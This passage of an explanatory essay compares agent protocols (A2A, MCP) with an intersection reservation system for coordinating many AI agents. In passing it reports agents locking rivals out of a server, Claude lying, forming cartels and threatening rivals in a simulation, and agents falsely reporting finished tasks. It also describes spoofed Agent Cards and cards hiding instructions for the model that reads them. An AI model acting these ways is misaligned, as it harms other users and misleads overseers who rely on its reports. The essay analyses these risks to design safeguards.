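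The November team had no such platform and no human director. It had one lead agent, 999 helpers and more general tools:

- **A shared database.** Agents used it to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. If two agents tried to claim the same task at once, the database could accept one claim and refuse the other, much as an intersection manager does with tiles.
- **A separate machine for each agent.** When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.
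- **An automatic check.** A program tested every proof that an agent submitted to the shared project, so a false report of success could not become the basis for someone else's work.

Martin does not report runs that left out one of these at a time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The hierarchy may have mattered least. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference. Changing the model did affect the results. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes to the shared code, respectively, but few of them made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, though the games were bad with every model.

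The proof was also unusually suitable for a team because it divides into many small statements, and a computer can tell whether each is finished. The team started with a list of 60 statements and 47 smaller results from the September proof, so its speed is not a fair measure of progress since then. The search for security flaws can be divided similarly. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working alone found 21 using about a quarter as much text. But about half of the team's finds were outside the areas the lone agents searched, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient.

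### How far the results carry over

Giving agents contradictory orders and full control of one server can easily make them fight, so the turf war is weak evidence of how often such conflicts happen. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no rate. The models that failed the number game were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training). Their failure seems alarming because the game is so simple, but it doesn't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would fail too.

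Most of the experiments also used copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more because they will have different histories and makers. That would make it less likely for 18 of 30 agents to pick the same name, but coordination could still fail for other reasons. In the driving study, the identical models coordinated well, but the differently trained ones did not. Copies tend to share conventions as well as mistakes, and a mixed group may share neither. Groups of copies are also realistic, since whole robotaxi fleets running the same software have stalled.

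The strongest objection is that the models are improving quickly. Within a few versions of Claude, turf wars went from usually ending in a lockout or a stalemate to usually ending in a truce. Hammond and colleagues expect greater capability to reduce failures among agents that share a goal, because such agents mainly need to communicate and to predict one another. They are less hopeful about agents with different goals. A more capable agent may be better at getting its own way, and Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

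Newer models can also behave worse than older ones. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten its rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the model harder for other agents to exploit, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. The operator of a shared system cannot rely on every participant being the latest model, or on the next version being better behaved. Limits on repeated requests and numbered branch names take almost no effort to add, and they work with both old and new models.

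## What agent protocols specify, compared with an intersection manager

Developers can put such limits into the software around the agents or into the protocols that agents use to communicate. The two main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets independent agents assign tasks to one another. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

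MCP names its versions by date. The current version is 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) targets 30 March 2027 for the next. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). MuleSoft's software still used version 1.0.0 in November (MuleSoft, *A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026).

### What one agent sends another

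Suppose a shop's purchasing agent wants a haulage company's agent to plan a delivery. Under A2A, the exchange goes like this:

1. The purchasing agent downloads the haulier's Agent Card, a public file that lists the agent's skills, its web address and how to log in.
2. It sends a message describing the job, along with its credentials.
3. The haulier's agent either answers directly or opens a task, which has its own number and a state such as "working".
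4. If the haulier's agent needs more information or somebody's permission, it changes the state to "input required" or "authorization required" and waits.
5. When it finishes, it attaches the delivery plan and marks the task "completed". A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

The purchasing agent can ask for the state from time to time, keep a connection open, or give an address for updates. It never sees the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

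The haulier's agent may in turn use MCP to look up a map or book a lorry. It calls a named tool with the necessary details, and the program that offers the tool (the "tool program") returns a result.

A car asks an intersection manager only for permission to cross and then drives itself through, whereas an agent using A2A delegates the work to another agent, so it relies on that agent's report of what happened.

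### Eight points of comparison

The table compares A2A and MCP with Dresner and Stone's reservation protocol. The A2A column follows the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, and the MCP column mainly follows Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) and *Cancellation* (2026). "Must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option.

| Point | Reservation protocol | MCP | A2A |
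|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each car gives a number; proof of identity is left to cryptography | Clients should identify themselves in every request | Agents must authenticate every request and may sign their cards |
| Exclusive claims | The manager must never give one tile to two cars at once | Left to the tool | None of the eleven operations reserves anything |
| Silence | Stay out | If the connection breaks, the client must send a new request | The task may continue, and the client can look it up |
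| Time limits | Every slot has a start and an end | Every request should have a timeout | Recommended for delivering updates, but not for tasks |
| Cancellation | The car gives up its slot and tells the manager | The tool program should stop, but may ignore the message if it can't | The agent tries to stop, without guaranteeing success |
| Stop signal to all | The manager refuses new requests and can broadcast an alarm | None; each cancellation covers one request | None; each cancellation covers one task |
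| Independent checks | None in 2008; later designs add cameras and radar | Left to the client | Left to the client |
| Fallback | Stop at the line and ask again | The tool program may ask for information or approval | The task may pause for information or authorization |

A2A is much stricter than the 2008 reservation protocol about who is sending a message. Its weak point is the Agent Card, because signing it is optional. Ghumare describes an attack in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the web address, so the work goes to the attacker. A card can also carry hidden instructions for the language model that reads it.

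A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. The client must still decide whether to trust the key holder. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) calls signed cards "cryptographic identity verification", which overstates what they do. Authentication also would not prevent a Sybil attack by a company that issues valid credentials to a thousand copies of one agent. An intersection manager with a camera can check that a car exists, but the nearest equivalent for software is a limit on each customer's account.

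Other software can easily supply exclusive claims. Databases have long used locks, which let one program change a record while the others wait. But a lock works only if every agent has to go through it. An agent with full control of a machine can ignore the lock, much as a human driver without a radio can ignore a reservation, so the machine's owner also has to restrict permissions.

### When no reply comes

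A car can repeat a Request without harm because it is only asking for permission. A message to an agent may be an instruction to do something, such as pay an invoice. If the agent pays but its reply is lost, the sender may repeat the message and the agent could pay the invoice twice.

A2A gives each message an identifier, which agents may use to recognise duplicates but don't have to. Under MCP, a client that loses its connection must repeat the request under a new identifier, so the server cannot recognise the repeat from the protocol's identifier alone. The usual remedy is for the tool to require a second identifier, such as an invoice number, that stays the same across retries.

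The A2A specification is also inconsistent about how soon an agent should reply to a message. One passage requires an immediate reply, while another makes the agent wait by default until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and suspects that it causes many timeouts. A client that gives up too early may then repeat a task that is still running.

MCP's official TypeScript software handles a missing reply differently depending on the connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, if a tool program on the same computer doesn't answer the opening message, the client treats it as an older version and tries the older opening message. If a web service doesn't answer, the client reports an error. This is sensible, since some older programs never answered unfamiliar messages, and the client should not treat a crashed web service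 as an old one.

MCP recommends a maximum timeout even when progress reports keep arriving, because a faulty program could report progress forever. But a timeout only limits how long the client waits. It doesn't release the resources the task was using, whereas a reserved slot at an intersection ends on its own. Software can get the same effect with a lease, a lock that expires at a set time.

Neither protocol requires an agent to undo its work after a cancellation. Under MCP, a client should also ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled a request. If the tool finished before the cancellation took effect, the client may therefore discard the response showing that the work was done. It is safest to check the invoice or the file itself before trying again.

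### Stopping everyone and checking their work

A client that wanted to stop 250 A2A tasks would have to list them in pages of up to 100 and then cancel each one, which takes

3 + 250 = 253 requests

It could do this only for tasks it had permission to see. In a May 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol, tool programs cannot send requests to their clients, so they cannot directly order an agent to stop. But they can refuse further calls, much as an intersection manager refuses new reservations after a crash.

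The operator of a shared system can also take blunter measures, such as cancelling passwords or disconnecting machines, which can interrupt work halfway through. An intersection manager has less control, because it cannot take back a slot it has granted.

A task marked "completed" is only the agent's own report, and agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The client can check some work easily, by running tests on new code or asking the bank whether a payment arrived. Other work is harder to check; a qualified person has to read legal advice, for example.

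Both protocols often fall back on a person. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* describes a tool that needs approval before it releases software to the public. Under A2A, an agent that needs permission can pass the question to the agent that hired it, and so on until it reaches someone who can answer. This works well for occasional questions. If thousands of tasks paused at once, the people answering would face a backlog like the one Waymo's staff faced during the power cut, and any locks held by the paused tasks would delay other agents.

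### Two agents on one server

Suppose a server has 16 gigabytes of memory, and its programs already use 10. Agent A has to install a database that needs 4 gigabytes, and agent B has to install a search engine that needs 5. Without coordination, the following could happen.

| Time | Event | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A checks the server and finds 6 GB free | 10 GB |
| 10:01 | B checks the server and finds 6 GB free | 10 GB |
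| 10:02 | A starts the database | 14 GB |
| 10:03 | B starts the search engine | 19 GB |

Each agent checked carefully, but the server is now 3 gigabytes short. It may become very slow or shut down one of the programs, possibly one that neither agent installed.

Under reservation rules, a manager would treat memory like tiles. It would confirm A's request for 4 gigabytes and record it in the same step. When B asked for 5, the total would come to 19, so the manager would refuse. B could ask again later or look for another server.

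Under MCP, both agents would call an installation tool, and both calls would be valid. The result depends on how somebody wrote the tool. If it locks the memory record while it checks and updates the total, B gets an error. If it checks first and updates later, both installations may go ahead. A lost reply could even let A overload the server alone. If the tool installed a second copy of the database when A repeated its request, the total would be

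10 + 4 + 4 = 18 GB

Under A2A, both agents would send messages to a third agent in charge of the server, and that agent would open a task for each. If it handled one task at a time and kept an accurate record, it would be doing the job of an intersection manager, but if it started both at once, it could make the same mistake as A and B. A and B might not spot the conflict, because a client can list only the tasks it has permission to see. The third agent would do better to have an ordinary program with a lock calculate the total than to keep it in its own notes.

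Leases also need a precaution against agents that act after their lease expires. Suppose A takes a ten-minute lease on the server's settings, then waits twelve minutes for a person to approve its plan. After eleven minutes, B takes over the lease and changes the settings. A then resumes and overwrites B's work. The server can prevent this by numbering the leases and rejecting any change made under an old number. An intersection manager lacks this protection because it cannot physically stop a car that arrives late.

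### Where the comparison breaks down

An intersection manager has a complete map of what cars can compete for. No one can map everything that agents might compete for in open-ended tasks. Two agents might edit separate files, each under a proper lock, and still break a program because one renamed a function that the other's code uses. Automated tests may catch this, but they catch only problems somebody thought to test for.

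Cars also share a goal, whereas agents may have goals that cannot all be achieved, as in Anthropic's sabotage experiment. Agents may also cooperate too well, since a group of sellers could fix prices while respecting every lock and login rule.

Agents are far easier to copy than cars. A company can start a thousand copies in minutes, delete them and start a thousand more under new names. A record of behaviour is therefore of little use unless it is tied to the company rather than the individual agent.

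A car can usually wait safely at the line, but an agent may not be able to stop safely halfway through a job. Suppose an agent moving $500 between two banks stops after the withdrawal but before the deposit. If both accounts were at one bank, its database could treat the two steps as a single transaction, so either both would happen or neither would. With two banks, the agent may need to send the money back, and lost messages can leave the banks unsure whether they agree on what happened.

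On the other hand, agents can often undo their mistakes. A team can restore an earlier version of its code, so it may be cheaper to let agents work at the same time and repair the occasional conflict. Let p be the chance of a conflict, c the time needed to repair it and w the average time spent waiting for a lock. Locking saves time only if

p × c > w

If one change in 50 causes a conflict that takes 30 minutes to repair, repairs take an average of 0.6 minutes per change, so a lock that makes agents wait two minutes on average would waste time. This reasoning does not apply to irreversible actions, such as publishing a password or deleting the only copy of a file. An agent should get exclusive permission before taking those, as a car does before entering an intersection.

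### Controls for one owner or several

Who can impose these controls depends on who owns the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish three situations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published in August 2026. The last column applies them to the server example.

| Who governs the agents | Who can act | On the shared server |
|---|---|---|
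| One organisation | It can change any agent or rule | It can make every agent use the lock |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | No member can control the others' agents | A contract can require the lock and say who pays for damage |
| No common authority | Control depends on public infrastructure and collective action | The server's owner can refuse access, but cannot control what the agents do elsewhere |

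The report also sorts controls by what they do. Prevention controls make a failure less likely, as the memory lock does. Recovery controls limit the damage, for example by restarting a program that has run out of memory. Both depend on foundational controls such as identity and shared logs. Assurance means checking that the other controls work, perhaps by sending two installation requests at once to see whether the tool refuses one.

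Reid and colleagues do not prescribe particular controls, because the right choice depends on the possible harm and the cost of preventing it. They do suggest extending some familiar practices from human organisations to agents:

- give each agent only the permissions it needs
- don't let the same agent both propose and approve an important action
- keep records that show who did what
- investigate suppliers before relying on them

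They also call for an identifiable party to answer for each agent, since the threat of losing a job can't deter an agent that exists for only an hour. These requirements are sensible, and a single owner can meet most of them easily. Meeting them is harder when several companies are involved, because each company's records may cover only its own part of the activity.

An earlier paper from the same group covers agents within one organisation. Its central warning is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, identify six ways such a group can fail:

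- one agent's errors spread to others
- messages lose information or go round in circles
- agents built on similar models share the same weakness
- agents confirm one another's mistakes
- agents misjudge what others know or will do
- each agent pursues a reasonable aim, but the overall result is poor

A reservation system would do little to address most of these failures. The 2025 paper offers ways to study them but leaves the remedies to each organisation. It recommends starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to real consequences while people deliberately try to break it.

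It is unclear how many organisations face these problems. Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of companies for their 2026 report and found that few had deliberately set up agents to coordinate. A typical system passed a customer's question from one agent to another, with only one active at a time. Coding assistants that divide work among several agents were an exception. The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes A2A, reports that the protocol is used in finance, supply chains and Huawei's mobile devices. Both accounts may be true, since a phone's assistant can pass a request to an app without the two competing for anything.

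### One orchestrator or an open market

An orchestrator is a program or agent that assigns work to all the other agents. It can see every claim on a resource, so the agents don't have to agree among themselves. It can also stop all the agents at once, and its owner is clearly responsible when something goes wrong. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents had an orchestrator, though the team's other tools may have mattered more.

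The main objection to an orchestrator is that, like an intersection manager, it is a single point of failure. If it misinterprets the goal, every agent may pursue the wrong one. Competing companies are also unlikely to let a rival's program direct their agents.

An open market avoids this by letting each company choose which agents to hire, on the basis of price, speed and quality. Without a common protocol, developers have to write special code for each pair of systems. With 20 suppliers whose agents all need to work together, that could mean

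20 × 19 / 2 = 190 connections

whereas with A2A each supplier has to support only one protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that the standard itself needs neutral ownership, because its more than 150 supporters include direct competitors. That is a good argument for a shared language. It does not show that agents speaking it will share resources fairly, or that they won't collude.

Dresner and Stone's design suggests a compromise, with a manager for each crossing but none for the whole city. The owner of a server or database could likewise run a strict arbiter for that resource, while the agents that use it come from any company and compete freely. This would work best where the resource has a clear owner and the possible conflicts are easy to define, as with memory.

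Giving each resource an arbiter would not prevent problems that spread between resources. If several servers refused requests at once, the refused agents might all turn to the same backup service and overload it. Each arbiter would have followed its rules, like the manager in Levin and colleagues' example whose efficient crossing led every driver to take the same narrow road.
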